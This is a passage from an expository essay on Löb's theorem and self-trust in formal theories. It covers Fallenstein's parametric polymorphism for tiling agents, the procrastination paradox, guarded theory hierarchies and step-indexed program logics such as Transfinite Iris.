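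This was enough for the diagonalization lemma and Gödel's first theorem, but not for the derivability conditions that Löb's theorem needs. The talk's example is the function that adds 1. Church's thesis provides a formula for this function that Peano Arithmetic proves correct for 0, for 1, for 2 and so on, but the thesis does not provide a single proof that the formula is correct for all x. Conditions D2 and D3 require general proofs of this kind, because Peano Arithmetic has to prove statements about all proofs at once. The same gap between separate cases and a general statement keeps T from proving its own soundness.

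Bailitis and colleagues therefore produced two proofs, one in the proof assistant Rocq and one in Isabelle. The Rocq proof covers first-order arithmetic and assumes both the derivability conditions and Church's thesis. The Isabelle proof adds no axioms and extends Lawrence Paulson's earlier proof of Gödel's second theorem by about 100 lines. They had also begun to replace the assumptions in Rocq. They had checked D1 and D2, but not yet D3, for a candidate provability predicate in a version of Peano Arithmetic with built-in lists.

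Saitou and Noguchi proved these conditions for arithmetic in the proof assistant Lean 4. They first proved Löb's theorem for any provability predicate that satisfies the derivability conditions, in any theory that has the required self-referential sentences. They then constructed the standard provability predicate and proved that it satisfies D1, D2 and D3. Their results apply to theories that include IΣ₁, a fragment of Peano Arithmetic that allows induction only for properties of the form "some number passes this mechanical test".

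Saitou and Noguchi know of no earlier full machine-checked proof of the incompleteness theorems carried out entirely within arithmetic. Paulson's proof, for example, used a theory of finite sets. Because writing out formal derivations about formal derivations would have been impractical, they showed instead that the required sentences are true in every model of the theory. By Gödel's completeness theorem, the theory therefore proves them. Saitou and Noguchi also machine-checked Solovay's theorem that the modal logic GL captures the laws of provability.

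A machine-checked proof of Löb's theorem makes the theorem more certain, but the limit it describes still applies. Lean can prove that Peano Arithmetic is sound because it is strong enough to construct the natural numbers and show that the axioms are true of them, but Lean's own theory is subject to the same limit.

Saitou and Noguchi also checked that IΣ₁ proves the weak Löb axiom. Any agent that reasons with a modest amount of arithmetic can therefore prove Löb's theorem about its own theory, but doing so does not exempt the agent from the theorem.

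## Provable now, true one step later

In 2012 Fallenstein proposed a theory with a weaker principle of self-trust than the soundness schema. Under this principle, whatever the theory proves is true with one step fewer remaining. An agent that reasons in this theory can approve a successor that reasons in the same theory. Fallenstein called the idea parametric polymorphism, and Yudkowsky and Herreshoff included it in their 2013 paper on tiling agents.

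### A game about rewriting oneself

The idea began with a game in Fallenstein's *An angle of attack on Open Problem #1* (2012). A player starts with one point. In each round, an opponent shows the player the code of a program, and the player can take the winnings, double the score or self-destruct, which forfeits everything. If the player doubles, that program makes the next round's choice after seeing the code of another program. The opponent wants somebody to self-destruct, so the player should double only on programs that never self-destruct and that double only on programs with the same property. The game captures one part of the problem of successors, which is how to check that a rewrite preserves an agent's goal. It doesn't cover whether the rewrite is an improvement.

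A cautious player doubles only after proving, in some theory, that the next program is safe. Let PA(0) be Peano Arithmetic, and let PA(n + 1) be PA(n) plus the soundness schema for PA(n). Let AI(n) be the program that doubles when it finds a proof in PA(n) that the next program is safe. AI(7) accepts AI(6), because PA(7) proves that any program PA(6) proves safe is safe. The same reasoning does not let AI(7) accept itself. Each program in a chain must therefore use a weaker theory than the one before, until the chain reaches AI(0), which has no weaker theory in the hierarchy left for its successor to use.

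Fallenstein got around this by counting steps. A program is safe for n steps if no sequence of at most n decisions, starting with its own and continuing with those of the programs accepted along the way, ends in self-destruction. This property is closed downwards, like the verifiers' claims about crashes, and every program is safe for 0 steps. Fallenstein added to the language of arithmetic a symbol κ for a natural number that the theory does not specify, and let a program double when it can prove that the next program is safe for κ steps.

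The name comes from programming, where a polymorphic function works for data of any type. The simplest example returns its input unchanged. In a basic type system no function can take itself as input, but a polymorphic one can, because the function and the copy it receives as input have different types. Fallenstein wanted a theory that could similarly occupy several levels of the hierarchy at once. The first proof had an error, and Fallenstein posted a corrected version in August 2012.

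### The axiom and why it is sound

The corrected theory, here called Tκ, consists of Peano Arithmetic in the language with κ and one further axiom for each sentence φ:

If κ > 0 and Tκ proves φ, then φ[κ−1].

Here φ[κ−1] is φ with every κ replaced by κ − 1. If φ is "program p is safe for κ steps", then φ[κ−1] is "program p is safe for κ − 1 steps". If φ does not mention κ, then φ[κ−1] is φ. The axioms of Tκ refer to proofs in Tκ. This is harmless in itself, since Gödel's coding lets a theory refer to its own axioms, just as a program can refer to its own code.

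To show that the axioms are true, we have to fix a value for κ. Call a sentence true at n if it is true of the ordinary natural numbers when κ stands for n. The proof goes up from 0:

1. At 0, the condition κ > 0 is false, so every new axiom is automatically true. The axioms of Peano Arithmetic are true as well. Since the rules of logic lead from true sentences only to true ones, all theorems of Tκ are true at 0.
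2. Suppose that all theorems are true at n, and take the axiom for some φ at n + 1. If Tκ does not prove φ, the axiom is true because its condition fails.
3. If Tκ does prove φ, then φ is true at n by the supposition. When κ is n + 1, κ − 1 is n, so φ[κ−1] is true at n + 1. The axiom is true in this case too.
4. All axioms, and hence all theorems, are therefore true at n + 1.

By induction, every theorem of Tκ is true at every n. Tκ is therefore consistent, because a contradiction is not true at any n.

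Step 3 works because whether Tκ proves φ does not depend on the value of κ. A proof is a list of symbols, so a list that proves φ when κ stands for 8 also proves it when κ stands for 7.

This argument closely follows the proof of Löb induction, the verifiers' rule that P holds if ▷P implies P:

| | Löb induction for P | Soundness of Tκ |
|---|---|---|
| Claim | P holds at every count | all theorems are true at every value of κ |
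| At 0 | ▷P is automatically true, so P holds | κ > 0 is false, so the new axioms are true |
| From n to n + 1 | P holds at n, so ▷P holds at n + 1, so P holds there | theorems are true at n, so the new axioms are true at n + 1, so theorems are true there |

We can also derive the right-hand column by Löb induction. Let S hold at n when all theorems of Tκ are true at n and at every smaller number. Assuming ▷S, steps 1 to 4 give S, so ▷S → S holds. By Löb induction, S then holds at every n.

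This argument cannot be carried out in Tκ. S is a claim about the truth of all sentences in the language of Tκ, and by Tarski's theorem Tκ cannot define that notion of truth. Someone who wants to rely on the proof has to work in a stronger theory, just as the adequacy theorem for Iris is proved in Rocq.

### Reading κ as a number of steps

The match becomes exact if ▷φ is defined as "if κ > 0, then φ[κ−1]". At 0, ▷φ is automatically true. At n + 1, it is true exactly when φ is true at n. These are the two clauses that define "later". The axiom of Tκ can then be rearranged as

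□φ → ▷φ,

where □ stands for provability in Tκ. This is the delayed soundness schema. No published source that identifies the two in this way has turned up, so the identification is a reconstruction, though it requires only the definition of ▷ and a change in the order of the conditions.

The reading has limits, because step-counted propositions are closed downwards and many sentences of Tκ are not. The goal "safe for κ steps" is closed downwards, but "κ is even" is true at 2 and false at 1. So ▷(κ is even) is false at 2, and the law P → ▷P fails.

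For downward-closed goals, the delayed schema is weaker than ordinary soundness, because if p is safe for κ steps, it is also safe for κ − 1 steps. For other sentences, neither schema necessarily implies the other.

The logics also differ. Tκ is classical and evaluates an implication at a single value of κ, whereas in step-counted logic the implication must also hold at all smaller values. For example, if P is "κ = 0" and κ stands for 2, then P and ▷P are both false, so ▷P → P is true while P is false. Löb induction, stated as an implication, therefore fails in Tκ even for a sentence that is closed downwards.

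It survives as a rule about theorems. Suppose that Tκ proves ▷P → P for some sentence P. Then it also proves:

1. □P → ▷P (delayed soundness schema)
2. □P → P (from 1 and the supposition)
3. P (Löb's theorem, from 2)

So if Tκ proves ▷P → P, it proves P. Appel and colleagues' logic for machine code, in which propositions also need not be closed downwards, has the same restricted rule. In Tκ, Löb's theorem about proofs and delayed soundness together give Löb's rule, the induction rule that verifiers use.

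### Why Löb's theorem does not make Tκ inconsistent

One might expect Löb's theorem to be as fatal to Tκ as it is to a theory with the full soundness schema. Let φ be a false sentence that does not mention κ, such as 0 = 1. The axiom for φ amounts to

□φ → (κ > 0 → φ).

Löb's theorem requires □φ → φ, but the axiom gives this implication only when κ > 0. The usual derivation still reaches □L → □φ for its self-referential sentence L, but the axiom then gives only □L → (κ > 0 → φ), which is too weak to prove L.

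A natural next attempt is to make the condition part of the sentence. Let ψ be κ > 0 → φ. If Tκ proved □ψ → ψ, Löb's theorem would give ψ. But the axiom for ψ replaces κ by κ − 1 inside ψ, and the result is

□ψ → (κ > 1 → φ).

The conclusion is weaker than ψ because it leaves out the case κ = 1. Applying the axiom to κ > 1 → φ gives κ > 2 → φ. Each attempt ends one step short of the premise Löb's theorem requires.

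The soundness proof shows that Tκ cannot prove □ψ → ψ. If it did, it would also prove ψ by Löb's theorem. Theorems are true at every value of κ, so ψ would be true at κ = 1. That would make φ true, but φ is false.

Tκ proves a conditional version of its own consistency. With a contradiction in place of φ, the axiom becomes "if κ > 0, then Tκ does not prove a contradiction". This is compatible with Gödel's second incompleteness theorem because Tκ cannot prove κ > 0, which is false when κ = 0.

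If we added κ > 0 as an axiom and let the schema refer to the enlarged theory, the schema's condition would always be met. The enlarged theory would then prove □φ → φ for every φ that does not mention κ, so by Löb's theorem it would be inconsistent. The trust in Tκ therefore depends on κ > 0, which the theory must never be able to prove.

One can safely add κ > 0 if the schema still refers to the original Tκ. Fallenstein made a similar point about the 2012 version, to which one can consistently add κ > 1, κ > 2, κ > 3 and so on, because any single proof uses only finitely many of these axioms. But an agent with the extra axioms trusts only proofs in the smaller theory, so it no longer has the same theory as the successors it approves.

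Tκ also proves nothing about ordinary numbers that Peano Arithmetic cannot prove. If a proof in Tκ ends in a sentence that does not mention κ, we can replace κ with 0 throughout. The special axioms then begin with "if 0 > 0", so Peano Arithmetic proves them, and the whole proof can be turned into one in Peano Arithmetic. An agent therefore gains from Tκ only when its goal mentions κ. Fallenstein noticed a similar limit on the first version and called it "rather weak" because it proved no more about ordinary numbers than PA(1).

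### Three days with the water tank

The agents in charge of the water tank can use Tκ if their goal is "the tank does not overflow during the next κ days". Suppose a new agent takes over each morning, and all the agents use the same theory and follow the same rule. An agent carries out a plan only after finding a proof in Tκ that the plan prevents an overflow for κ days, counting from today. If it finds no such proof, it shuts the valve for good.

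On Monday, the agent considers setting the valve to 4 and handing over to Tuesday's agent. It reasons as follows:

1. With the valve at 4, the tank does not overflow on Monday. This is a calculation about the tank.
2. If Tuesday's agent carries out a plan q, then Tκ proves that q prevents an overflow for κ days from Tuesday. This follows from the agent's code.
3. If κ > 0, then q prevents an overflow for κ − 1 days from Tuesday. This is the delayed soundness schema.
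4. So if κ > 0, the tank does not overflow on Monday or on the κ − 1 days that follow, which makes κ days in all. If Tuesday's agent finds no plan and shuts the valve, the conclusion is the same.
5. If κ = 0, there are no days to protect.

Monday's agent has now proved in Tκ that its plan prevents an overflow for κ days, and it may hand over. At line 3 it must reason about every plan q at once, since it does not know which one its successor will choose. Fallenstein's corrected theory allows this with a version of the axiom in which φ may contain a variable. The proof is short because Monday's agent never has to simulate its successor. In the game, the same reasoning lets a program accept both itself and a variant that searches many more theorems before it decides.

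Now let κ stand for 3. The soundness proof traces each day's trust back to the next agent, and κ falls by one each time:

| Agent | What it proves in Tκ | Value of κ | Days covered | Days left to its successor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monday's | no overflow for κ days from Monday | 3 | Monday to Wednesday | Tuesday and Wednesday |
| Tuesday's | no overflow for κ days from Tuesday | 2 | Tuesday and Wednesday | Wednesday |
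| Wednesday's | no overflow for κ days from Wednesday | 1 | Wednesday | none |
| Thursday's | no overflow for κ days from Thursday | 0 | none | none |

We use the values in the third column to explain why Monday's conclusion is true at 3. Thursday's agent has exactly the same theory as Monday's agent and proves the same kind of claim about the days from Thursday on. With the earlier hierarchy, the agent's theory would have weakened from PA(3) on Monday to PA(0) on Thursday.

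The agents cannot know that κ is 3. Suppose their shared theory had κ = 3 as an axiom and its schema covered that axiom too. The theory would prove "κ = 3", and the schema would then give "κ − 1 = 3", which together imply 2 = 3. A countdown that every agent could derive from the theory would be contradictory, because every agent would derive the same number.

An observer who accepts the soundness proof can conclude more than any of the agents can. Monday's theorem is true whatever natural number κ stands for, so the tank does not overflow within n days, for any n. An overflow would have to happen on some particular day, so the tank never overflows.

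Tκ cannot in general make this last move. In ordinary logic, a proof about an unspecified number can become a proof about all numbers, as long as the axioms assume nothing special about that number. But the axioms of Tκ do assume something about κ. Tκ proves that if κ > 0, then Tκ is consistent. The observer sets κ to 1 and concludes that Tκ is consistent. If Tκ could replace κ with "every number", it would prove its own consistency, which Gödel's second theorem rules out.

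An agent in this chain has a general reason to act on the proofs of a successor that uses the same theory, which the plain soundness schema could not safely provide. As in program verification, however, the work is still divided between the agent, which proves a claim containing κ, and somebody with a stronger theory, who concludes that the claim holds for every κ.

### Alternatives and a version for set theory

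Fallenstein's game also has a solution without κ. In the LessWrong discussion, Wei Dai proposed a program that uses its own source code (quining) to recognise programs that behave as it does. It accepts faster or shorter versions if it can prove them equivalent to itself, as well as versions that use a higher level of the hierarchy PA(n).

Yudkowsky objected that the quining solutions he and Herreshoff had considered treat "modify self" differently from every other action. An agent that built a copy of itself out of transistors would not give that copy the special treatment. Tκ makes no such distinction, because Monday's agent relies only on the fact that its successor acts on proofs in Tκ, regardless of who built the successor or how it works.

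Yudkowsky also wanted a parent to trust a child whose exact actions it cannot predict. Another commenter answered with a version of the game in which each program receives its successor in encrypted form and later programs have more time to run. The first program cannot work out most of its successors' strategies, yet a quining program still wins. When Wei Dai asked Fallenstein for a problem that parametric polymorphism could solve and quining could not, Fallenstein had none at hand. The case for Tκ over quining therefore depended on how naturally it would extend beyond the game, which nobody had yet demonstrated.

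In the same discussion, a commenter called Giles suggested a third approach, in which the agent proves that safety proofs will exist in the future instead of trying to prove safety directly. Fallenstein thought it felt like another instance of parametric polymorphism. James Payor returned to the approach in *Working through a small tiling result* (2025). He reports that it seems to produce basic tiling but expects it to be brittle.

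Fallenstein's later work moved from arithmetic to stronger theories. With ordinary reflection, a successor that reasons in plain HOL lacks the large cardinal that justified trust in it, so it cannot trust the next agent in the same way. Fallenstein and Kumar implemented model polymorphism to reduce this asymmetry. It lets a verifier use reflection repeatedly on a system that replaces itself, including the part that does the replacing. According to MIRI, the technique had already passed peer review for a 2014 conference on artificial general intelligence.

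The 2012 post gives a simple example of one proof working at several levels of set theory. Three collections of sets, each contained in the next, all satisfy the usual axioms. It follows from these axioms that if some set is a model of set theory, then set theory is consistent. In the middle collection this theorem applies to the smallest one, and in the largest it applies to both of the others. As with κ, the proof stays the same while its subject moves down a level. In the HOL version, the levels come from the hierarchy of large cardinals.

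## What a countdown cannot provide

Parametric polymorphism lets every agent in a chain use the same theory, but κ falls by one at each handover, and the agents' proofs don't cover the time after it reaches 0. One might try to avoid this by starting κ at an infinite ordinal. The ordinals continue the count past the natural numbers. After 0, 1, 2 and so on comes ω, the first infinite ordinal, then ω + 1, ω + 2 and eventually ω + ω.

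### Counting down from ω

The hierarchy PA(0), PA(1), PA(2) and so on starts with Peano Arithmetic (PA), and each later theory adds the soundness schema for the one before. The hierarchy extends to infinite ordinals. PA(ω) has all the axioms of the finite levels, PA(ω + 1) adds the soundness schema for PA(ω), and the construction continues for as long as we have a computable notation for the ordinals. An agent that uses one of these theories can approve a successor that uses any earlier one.

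An agent with T + ω can choose a successor with T + n for any finite n, such as 1,000 or 1,000,000, but that choice leaves room for at most n further handovers. An agent with T + (ω + ω) can choose a successor with T + (ω + 1,000). When the chain comes down to T + ω a thousand handovers later, the agent then in charge picks a new number, so the first agent cannot say how long the chain will be. The chain is still finite, because every nonempty collection of ordinals has a smallest member, and a sequence that decreased forever would not have one.

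Löb induction also depends on the fact that ordinals cannot descend forever, since it works by ruling out a smallest counterexample. At a given ordinal, ▷P means that P holds at every smaller ordinal. If the scale did descend forever, P could be false at every point. ▷P would then be false everywhere too, so ▷P → P would be true everywhere, and we could use Löb's rule to derive P, which is false. A scale that supports Löb induction therefore cannot also supply an endless series of ever smaller theories.

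### Theories without a last member

Suppose we give up the ordinals and define an infinite series of theories U₀, U₁, U₂, …, each consisting of PA and the soundness schema for the next. The indices increase along the chain, so it never reaches a bottom. Gödel's coding allows this definition, and the theories are identical except for a numeral. Without the numeral, we would have a single theory containing its own soundness schema, and by Löb's theorem that theory would be inconsistent.

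Keeping the numeral does not help. Let φ be any sentence, and let A be the sentence "every Uₙ proves φ".

1. Suppose that PA proves A. Every Uₙ includes PA, so Uₙ proves "Uₙ₊₁ proves φ".
2. Uₙ also has the axiom "if Uₙ₊₁ proves φ, then φ", so Uₙ proves φ. This applies to every n, so A is true.
3. PA can carry out lines 1 and 2 itself. It therefore proves □A → A, where □ stands for provability in PA.
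4. By Löb's theorem, PA proves A.

Since PA proves only truths, every Uₙ proves φ, and φ could be a contradiction.

Marcello Herreshoff found a way to block line 3, and the 2013 tiling paper includes it. Let ψ(n) be the statement "n does not code a proof of a contradiction in ZF", where ZF is Zermelo-Fraenkel set theory. The new axioms of Uₙ have ψ(n) as a guard:

ψ(n) → (if Uₙ₊₁ proves φ, then φ).

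If ZF is consistent, PA proves each of ψ(0), ψ(1), ψ(2), … by calculation. Each Uₙ can therefore remove its own guard, and it still proves the soundness of Uₙ₊₁. But PA cannot prove that ψ(n) holds for every n, because that would amount to proving ZF consistent. Line 3 requires a single PA proof that covers all the theories, which is no longer available.

The guarded theories are consistent if ZF is. Fallenstein's *An infinitely descending sequence of sound theories each proving the next consistent* gives a version of this proof for a related series, and the same reasoning works here. If ZF is inconsistent, the guard first fails at some number m, where PA refutes ψ(m) by calculation, and U_m proves no more than PA. The theory before it amounts to T + 1, the one before that to T + 2, and U₀ to T + m. ZF proves that all of these are consistent, so ZF proves "if ZF is inconsistent, then U₀ is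 consistent", or equivalently "if U₀ is inconsistent, then ZF is consistent". If U₀ is in fact inconsistent, ZF can prove this and therefore prove its own consistency, which by Gödel's second theorem makes ZF inconsistent.

The series is endless, but PA cannot rule out that it stops at some m. As a result, the agents prove a false theorem. The proof repeats the four lines with φ replaced by F, the sentence "ZF is inconsistent". At line 2, Uₙ proves that Uₙ₊₁ proves F. If ψ(n) is true, the guarded axiom gives F. If ψ(n) is false, then n codes a proof of a contradiction in ZF, so F holds again. PA can carry out this argument for all n at once because it works whether or not the guard holds. By Löb's theorem, every Uₙ proves that ZF is inconsistent.

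An agent using U₀ can also show, for any given number, that it does not code a contradiction in ZF. Yet the agent has proved that some number does, and it will never find one. The same error could affect a goal such as "the tank is refilled some day", which has the same form as F.

### An attempt to let κ be an ordinal

Another attempt to remove the countdown started from parametric polymorphism. In Fallenstein's theory, κ is a number of time steps, and the goal mentions it. A later variant treats κ as an abstract number and removes the time limit from the goal. The agent consults a black box, which confirms that κ > n for any n the agent asks about. The agent's theory still implies that κ is some finite number, so the agent wrongly expects its chain of equally trusting successors to end.

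Letting κ stand for an ordinal corrects this expectation. An agent that had confirmed κ ≥ ω would know that the chain is infinite. It would need κ ≥ ω + 1 to know that its successor will also know this, and κ ≥ ω + ω to know that all the agents will.

A critic objected that ordinals cannot decrease forever, so the chain could be arbitrarily long but never infinite. The author replied that nothing decreases in this system, because after m steps the box checks whether n + m is below κ instead of whether n is. The critic also asked what a confirmation from the box means logically. If the agent has "κ exceeds every n" as an axiom, its theory is inconsistent. If it can prove each case but not the general claim, the variant is Herreshoff's guard in another form. According to the author, the agent acts on the box's answers without proving them.

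Neither objection was decisive, but the author later posted a notice that the ordinal version was wrong. To approve a successor, the parent has to infer its own goal at κ from the successor's goal at κ − 1. But ω has no predecessor, so the agent cannot assume that κ has one. The author did not withdraw the earlier version, which used natural numbers.

### A button that nobody presses

Suppose there is one agent for each day, without end, and at least one of them has to press a button. The agent for day n uses the guarded theory Uₙ. If it finds a proof in Uₙ that a later agent will press the button, it leaves the button alone. If it has found no such proof by the end of the day, it presses the button. This rule is meant to avoid unnecessary work.

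Let Eₙ be the sentence "some agent after day n presses the button". Uₙ proves Eₙ as follows:

1. If the next day's agent presses the button, Eₙ is true.
2. If it does not, it has found a proof of Eₙ₊₁ in Uₙ₊₁. This follows from its code.
3. By the soundness of Uₙ₊₁, Eₙ₊₁ is true, so someone presses the button even later, and Eₙ is true in this case too.

The proof is short, so the agent for day n finds it and leaves the button alone. The agents for all the other days do the same. Nobody ever presses the button, although every agent has a proof that somebody will. Each step of the argument defers the press by one day, but the argument has no base case in which an agent presses the button.

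In *The Procrastination Paradox*, Yudkowsky reports a theorem by Herreshoff, Fallenstein and Stuart Armstrong. If each theory in an infinite series extending PA proves the soundness of the next, then all of them have only nonstandard models. The button example suggests why. Eₙ is false of the ordinary numbers, so a theory that proves it cannot be true of them. In a model of Uₙ, an agent presses the button, but only on a day whose number is nonstandard. A cleverer guard would not make Herreshoff's repair sound, because the theorem applies to any such series.

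The paradox also arises for agents that use probabilities. Suppose an oracle gives the agent for day n the probability pₙ₊₁ that somebody presses the button on day n + 1 or later. The agent must press if pₙ₊₁ is below 1 and may choose either action otherwise. If it presses, pₙ is 1, and if it does not, pₙ equals pₙ₊₁. If pₙ were below 1, pₙ₊₁ would be below 1 too. The agent for day n would then have had to press, which would make pₙ equal to 1. So the oracle must always answer 1. These answers are consistent even if every agent relies on the next one and nobody presses.

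Agents that use Fallenstein's Tκ avoid this failure because Tκ is sound. At line 3, the delayed soundness schema gives Eₙ₊₁ only if κ > 0, which Tκ cannot prove. The first agent finds no proof that a later agent will act, so it fails to delegate the task and presses the button itself.

Putting κ into the goal helped with the tank, but it does not help here. "Somebody presses the button within κ days" is false at κ = 0, so Tκ never proves it. If the goal were instead "no failure shows within κ days", agents that never touch the button would satisfy it for every κ, because a stretch of days without a press never counts as a failure when somebody might still press the next day. Likewise, agents that shut the valve on the first day and leave it shut satisfy "no overflow for κ days", even if nobody ever gets water from the tank.

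Computer scientists call "the tank never overflows" a safety property, because any violation appears after finitely many steps. "Somebody eventually presses the button" is a liveness property, and only an infinite run can violate it.

For safety goals, an endless chain can avoid both a countdown and false theorems. Fallenstein's note describes a series of theories V₀, V₁, V₂, ... that he and Christiano found by requiring less than soundness. Each Vₙ is PA plus the axiom "if ψ(n), then Vₙ₊₁ is consistent". The note defines ψ using ZFC, which is ZF plus the axiom of choice. If ZFC is consistent, then every Vₙ is consistent and its added axiom is true.

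For the tank, the consistency of Vₙ₊₁ is enough to guarantee that its safety proofs are correct. Suppose Vₙ₊₁ proved that a valve setting would never cause an overflow, but the setting caused one on day 212. If the tank's behaviour is computable, PA could confirm the overflow by calculation. Vₙ₊₁ would then prove both that the overflow happens and that it does not, so it would be inconsistent. Vₙ can carry out this argument, so it proves that its successor's safety proofs are correct. The argument fails for the button because, if Eₙ₊₁ is false, no particular day shows it. Vₙ₊₁ could therefore in principle prove Eₙ₊₁ falsely and still be consistent.

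Each Vₙ is stronger than the next one, since it proves the next one consistent, but the agents need not lose much. Logicians measure a theory's strength by its proof-theoretic ordinal. Ordinals cannot decrease forever, so this measure stays the same from some point in the series on. Fallenstein conjectured that it never changes at all, but had not had time to check.

A deadline turns the button into a safety problem. If the goal is "somebody presses by day 10", the agent for day 10 cannot leave the job to anyone, and the others can rely on that. Discounting has a similar effect, because if a late press is worth very little, almost all the value depends on the early days. Discounting less clearly suits a goal like the survival of a civilisation, where a long period followed by extinction may be much worse than survival without end.

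Some readers found it hard to take the paradox seriously because it requires infinitely many days, and many methods of reasoning give bad answers in infinite problems. Others replied that a person sees at once that the only way to be sure the button gets pressed is to press it now. A formal theory of self-trust that does not reproduce that judgment has left out part of how people reason.

### Programs that must finish

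Verifiers run into the same limit. A program that only jumps back to its own first instruction never crashes and never finishes. In Iris, the specification wp e {φ} requires that e not get stuck and that φ be true of its result, if it has one. Löb induction proves this for the jumping program, much as it proved the earlier loop safe, and φ can be any property, even one that no value satisfies. The proof is correct because the specification does not require the program to finish.

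The missing guarantee matters in practice. *Transfinite Iris* (Spies, Gäher and colleagues, 2021) considers a function that speeds up another function by storing earlier results. Step-counted logics can prove that whenever the fast version returns an answer, the slow version returns the same one. But if a programmer makes a small mistake and the fast version calls itself with the same input instead of doing the computation, it runs forever on every input, and the same theorem is still provable.

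A natural way to express termination is "for some n, the program finishes within n steps". This fails with natural-number step counts because the logic can use a different n at each count. The simplest example is Gratzer's doomsday proposition, "for some n, a contradiction holds n steps later". It holds at count 5 with n = 6, at count 6 with n = 7, and so on, but no single n works for every count. The agents put off pressing the button in a similar way, since each can rely on it being pressed on a later day.

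Spies and colleagues call the missing feature the existential property. If a logic with this property proves "some x satisfies Φ", then there is a particular x that satisfies Φ at every step count. They obtain the property by using ordinals as step counts. At step count ω, no n is large enough to make the doomsday proposition true, so it is no longer a theorem.

In general, suppose that "some x has property Φ" holds at every ordinal, but that for each x, "x has property Φ" fails at some ordinal. Take an ordinal β at least as large as all of these ordinals. A proposition that holds at an ordinal also holds at every smaller one, so "x has property Φ" fails at β for every x. Then "some x has property Φ" fails at β too, which contradicts the assumption. The argument does not work with natural numbers in place of ordinals, because when there are infinitely many x, there may be no natural number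 β at least as large as all the numbers where the property fails.

In the resulting logic, verifiers prove termination with time credits, which are different from the later credits of ordinary Iris. A verifier can remove a ▷ only by spending time credits. The proof about the jumping program therefore fails, because after one iteration the verifier has fewer credits than her assumption requires.

Earlier versions of time credits used natural numbers, so the verifier had to fix a maximum number of steps in advance. "This program finishes within 1,000 steps" is a safety property, which ordinary Iris can handle. But suppose a program calls a function u to get a number k, then calls a function f k times. If the verifier knows only that u finishes within a certain number of steps and returns a natural number, she has no maximum for the whole program. Spies and colleagues let her start with ω credits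 plus enough for u. She uses the latter to run u, learns k, and exchanges the ω for a finite number of credits that covers k calls to f. The credits can only decrease, and ordinals cannot decrease forever, which is also why every chain of weakening theories ends, so the program must finish.

Löb induction remains useful in this setting. In one of Spies and colleagues' examples, a loop takes tasks from a list and runs them, and those tasks may add new ones. The list can grow before it shrinks, so the verifier cannot use its length to prove that the loop ends. Instead, she requires anyone who adds a task to supply a fixed number of credits. She then applies Löb induction to the loop and uses those credits to remove the ▷ from her assumption on each iteration.

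Ordinals could help agents with the button in the same way. An agent with a budget of ω may put off pressing it, but to hand over to the next agent it has to lower the budget to some natural number n, which sets a deadline. Each later agent that waits has a smaller number, and the agent left with 0 has to press. The chain is still finite, but its length isn't fixed at the start. Fallenstein extended parametric polymorphism to such goals, where something must happen eventually but the agent may wait before choosing a deadline.

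Transfinite Iris lacks a rule of ordinary Iris, by which "later, some x has property Φ" implies "some x has property Φ later", provided that there is at least one x. The rule fails at ω, where the doomsday proposition holds later because it is true at every natural number, but no single n works for all of them. Spies and colleagues prove that no consistent logic can combine this rule with the existential property, Löb induction and the rule that P is a theorem if ▷P is. Let D be the doomsday proposition and assume ▷D. The first rule gives an n such that a contradiction holds n + 1 steps later, which implies D, so Löb induction proves D. The existential property then gives one fixed n, and applying the last rule n times removes the copies of ▷ and leaves a contradiction.

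A related rule for dividing up memory also fails. Spies and colleagues repaired several existing Iris proofs with small changes, but not the safety proof for the type system of the Rust programming language, which depends on the lost rules.

The work on Transfinite Iris also left termination of concurrent programs for later. When one thread waits for another, the program may finish only if scheduling is fair, meaning that every thread keeps getting a turn. According to *A flexible specification approach for verifying total correctness of fine-grained concurrent modules* (2023), Transfinite Iris does not cover such programs, but Fairis, another system built on Iris, does. *Modular termination verification with a higher-order concurrent separation logic (Intermediate report)* (2022) describes a method that matches each step of the program, apart from finitely many pauses, to a step of a simpler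 model. A proof that the model terminates under fair scheduling then shows that the program does too.

Some goals combine safety and liveness. A web server should answer every request, and someone should refill the water tank whenever it runs dry. *Structural Temporal Logic for Mechanized Program Verification* (2024) points out that such "always-eventually" properties need several nested inductions, while a step-indexed logic has only one index, even if that index is an ordinal. The paper's logic, ticl, builds these inductions into its definitions, but it lacks Iris's tools for reasoning about memory.

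## Whether an agent needs to prove its own soundness

Countdowns, guards and ordinals are all methods for an agent that acts only on proofs and so needs a proof that its successor's proofs are correct. People rely on arithmetic without a proof that their own reasoning is sound. Several proposals therefore drop part of this requirement by changing what counts as trust, what justifies an action, what the agent's logic assumes about knowledge, or whether the agent needs proofs at all.

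### Trust as a belief about the logic

The LessWrong post that tied soundness to a mapping between sentences and their subject matter drops the premise that trust must be a theorem. An agent that reasons in a logic L must believe that its proofs are good, or it would have no reason to act on them. Since L cannot describe its own mapping, the post places this belief outside L. An agent with this belief expects the conclusion of any proof in L to hold, whoever found the proof, so it can leave the search to a faster machine.

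A critic in the comments asked what logic the agent is then using. Let L′ be L together with the agent's belief about it. If the belief is "L is sound", L′ is consistent whenever L is sound. But agents of the same kind reason in L′, and the belief covers only L, so the agent trusts users of the weaker logic but not agents like itself. If the belief is "L together with this belief is sound", then L′ proves its own soundness and is inconsistent by Löb's theorem.

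The author answered that the other agent's beliefs don't matter as long as it produces only valid proofs in L. That is enough for an assistant that supplies proofs. Agent A at the water tank can also install B if B acts only on proofs in L. But B cannot then install a successor of its own kind, because it would have to rely on its belief about L, and A does not trust decisions based on that belief. The result is the old hierarchy of weakening theories with only two levels.

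The author conceded that trust in this sense covers what another agent proves, and treated whether that agent will act as promised as a separate problem. For the critic, solving the obstacle means that an agent can decide to delegate. The author also said that the agent's reasoning stays as it was. If so, the 2013 results still apply to it. The critic allowed that one could build an agent's basic decision-making on something other than logic and let the agent use logic as a tool. Someone would then have to explain how that other system comes to trust its successor.

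### Acting on what is assertible

In *Paradoxes of Rational Agency and Formal Systems That Verify Their Own Soundness*, Weaver (2013) changes what an agent must prove before it may act. Suppose a machine may perform an action once it has proved φ, and an assistant that uses the same theory reports a proof of φ. The machine has now established □φ but not φ, so it must check the proof itself, even though it can already predict the result.

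An obvious repair is to let □φ license whatever φ licenses. Weaver describes two cases that this does not cover:

- The machine proves "φ or □φ" but neither half separately.
- The action requires "for every n, ψ(n)", and the machine proves only that each ψ(n) has a proof.

No consistent theory that includes Peano Arithmetic can always infer "for every n, ψ(n)" from "each ψ(n) has a proof". Let ψ(n) be "n does not code a proof of a contradiction in this theory". The theory can show that each ψ(n) has a proof. If n codes no such proof, a calculation proves ψ(n). If n does code one, the theory is inconsistent and proves everything, including ψ(n). The inference would therefore let the theory prove its own consistency, which Gödel's second incompleteness theorem rules out.

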